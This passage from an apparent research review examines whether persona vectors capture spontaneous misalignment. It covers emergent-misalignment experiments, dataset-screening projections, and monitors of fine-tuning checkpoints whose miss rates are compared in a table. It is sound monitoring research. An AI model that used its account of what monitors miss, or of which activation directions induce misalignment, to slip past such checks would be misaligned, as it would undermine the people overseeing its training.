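Weckauff and colleagues also found that a classifier for harmful behavior trained on one model worked on the others. They consider this consistent with a 2025 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that models fine-tuned on different harmful data converge on similar representations. So there seems to be a common target that researchers could compare an evil vector with.

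### When the instruction part is useful

Some of what looks like an artifact may be part of the trait. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) generated responses with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct under a neutral system prompt, then ran the same responses through the model under two other prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations is the same kind of quantity as $C^+ - C^-$, the part of a persona vector that depends on having the system prompt in context.

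Nadaf extracted the main directions of this difference and removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. This reduced the share of misaligned responses from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without any harmful fine-tuning, produced misaligned responses up to 45.4 percent of the time.

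This is strong evidence that the effect of a persona prompt on fixed text can include something that also drives spontaneous misalignment. In the two-factor model, $a$ would then point partly along $b$, and removing all of $a$ would remove some of the trait. In the fine-tuning experiment, the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training data, so it may have blocked learning more broadly. Adding the directions to the untouched model avoids that problem, but all the results come from one model.

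In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reached a compatible conclusion without starting from persona prompts. They compared a model's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning, using a tool that splits activations into many recurring features. A feature for a toxic persona controlled the misalignment most strongly. If fine-tuning makes a model malicious partly by activating a persona, role-play isn't always a contaminant in an evil vector.

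*Personality Vector* (2025) provides weaker evidence. It compared the activations of a model prompted to show a personality with those of a model fine-tuned to have it, and found cosine similarities above 0.90 at every layer. But these are whole activations, and most of each activation has nothing to do with personality. If two activations share a component of length 3, and each adds a component of length 1 perpendicular to it, their cosine similarity is 0.9 even when the added components are perpendicular to each other. Comparing the personality changes would require subtracting the original model's activations first.

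### Prompted and natural hallucinations

The difference between instructed and spontaneous behavior may be especially large for hallucination. A model that invents a study because its prompt demands one may represent the study as invented, whereas a model that makes one up by mistake may not. A vector extracted from instructed responses could then detect deliberate invention but miss ordinary errors.

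*HACK* (2025) shows how to collect more natural examples, though it doesn't extract persona vectors. It studies hallucinations that occur even though the model knows the right answer. Some of its prompts imitate a hesitant user or contain small mistakes, which makes errors more likely. Because these prompts can seem artificial, the researchers added more realistic ones and had people rate how neutral they were. A similar set of errors would be a good test of whether a hallucination vector separates correct answers from wrong ones when no prompt asks for fabrication, ideally with separate results for facts the model knows and facts it doesn't.

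### Predicting the effects of training

Fine-tuning provides the best argument that filtered vectors represent the spontaneous trait. Anthropic reports that persona vectors can predict which training datasets will make a model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. The trained model shows the trait without being prompted to, so the vectors must contain something relevant to spontaneous behavior.

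The prediction uses the projection difference. For a question $x$, let $y$ be the response in the training data and $y'$ the response the model would have given before training. The score is

$$\Delta(x) = v \cdot \left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

where $a$ is the average activation over the response. A high score means that the training response lies further along the persona vector than the model's own. When Chen and colleagues selected real conversations with high scores and trained a model on them, it showed more of the trait than a model trained on random conversations. This still worked after they had used a language model to remove conversations that openly showed the trait. Some of the high-scoring examples weren't obviously problematic. For instance, requests for romantic role-play activated the sycophancy vector.

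But a vector doesn't have to be pure to predict well. Suppose it has a trait part of length 4 and a perpendicular instruction artifact of length 2. Let training on a dataset move the model by $s$ along the trait part and by $r$ along the artifact. The projection of this change is proportional to

$$4s + 2r$$

If training never moves the model along the artifact, $r$ is always zero and the projection predicts the trait change perfectly, however large the artifact is. If $r$ varies as much as $s$ but independently of it, the correlation is still 0.89. Successful prediction therefore shows that the vector has a useful trait part, but provides little information about what else it contains. The artifact could even improve prediction if harmful training also makes the model more inclined to play a character.

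In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) provide a demanding test of the filtered evil vector. They rebuilt the vector in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the original prompts and filter, then fine-tuned the models on various datasets, saving checkpoints during training. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its responses were misaligned.

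For each model, monitors were fitted on four datasets and tested on 468 checkpoints from three others. The table compares the evil vector with three alternatives.

| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change along the filtered evil vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the activation change in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
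| Change along the seven main directions of fine-tuning drift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Change along seven prompt-only trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |

The evil vector clearly detects spontaneous misalignment, but it ranked the checkpoints no better than the size of the activation change did, which does not measure evil. In these datasets, harmful training usually changed the activations more than harmless training, so a vector could rank the checkpoints well just by measuring how much the model had changed.

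The size of the change isn't always enough to predict misalignment, though. Nghiem and colleagues also trained the models on dangerous and safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The safe answers moved Llama about 72 percent as far along the study's seven trait directions as the dangerous ones did, and Qwen about 65 percent, yet the models trained on safe answers gave almost no misaligned responses. Running the evil vector on these matched datasets would be a much better test of whether it detects malice.

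The best monitor predicted spontaneous changes using prompt-only vectors, which involve no filtering, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Predicting these changes therefore doesn't require filtering.

This doesn't show that prompt-only vectors are better than filtered ones, because seven measurements contain more information than one. The two monitors also used different test prompts, 115 for the seven directions and 20 for the evil vector. A fair comparison would use filtered, unfiltered and prompt-only vectors for the same traits on the same prompts.

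Predictions for individual training examples can also fail when the data don't resemble the trait. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) mixed harmless and harmful examples, ranked them by projection and retrained Qwen2.5-7B on selected portions. Projections worked well for finding the bad medical advice and extreme opinions that made the model evil. They were much less reliable for incorrect math solutions, although training on these can also make a model evil. Projecting the training responses without subtracting the projections of the model's own responses sometimes failed completely.

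A persona vector may represent the right trait even when it fails to identify the training examples that cause it. A wrong answer to a math problem, for example, may contain little malice for a projection to detect, yet training on it can still make the model more malicious. Kowal and colleagues got their best results by combining the same kind of vector with an estimate of how each example would change the model's weights.
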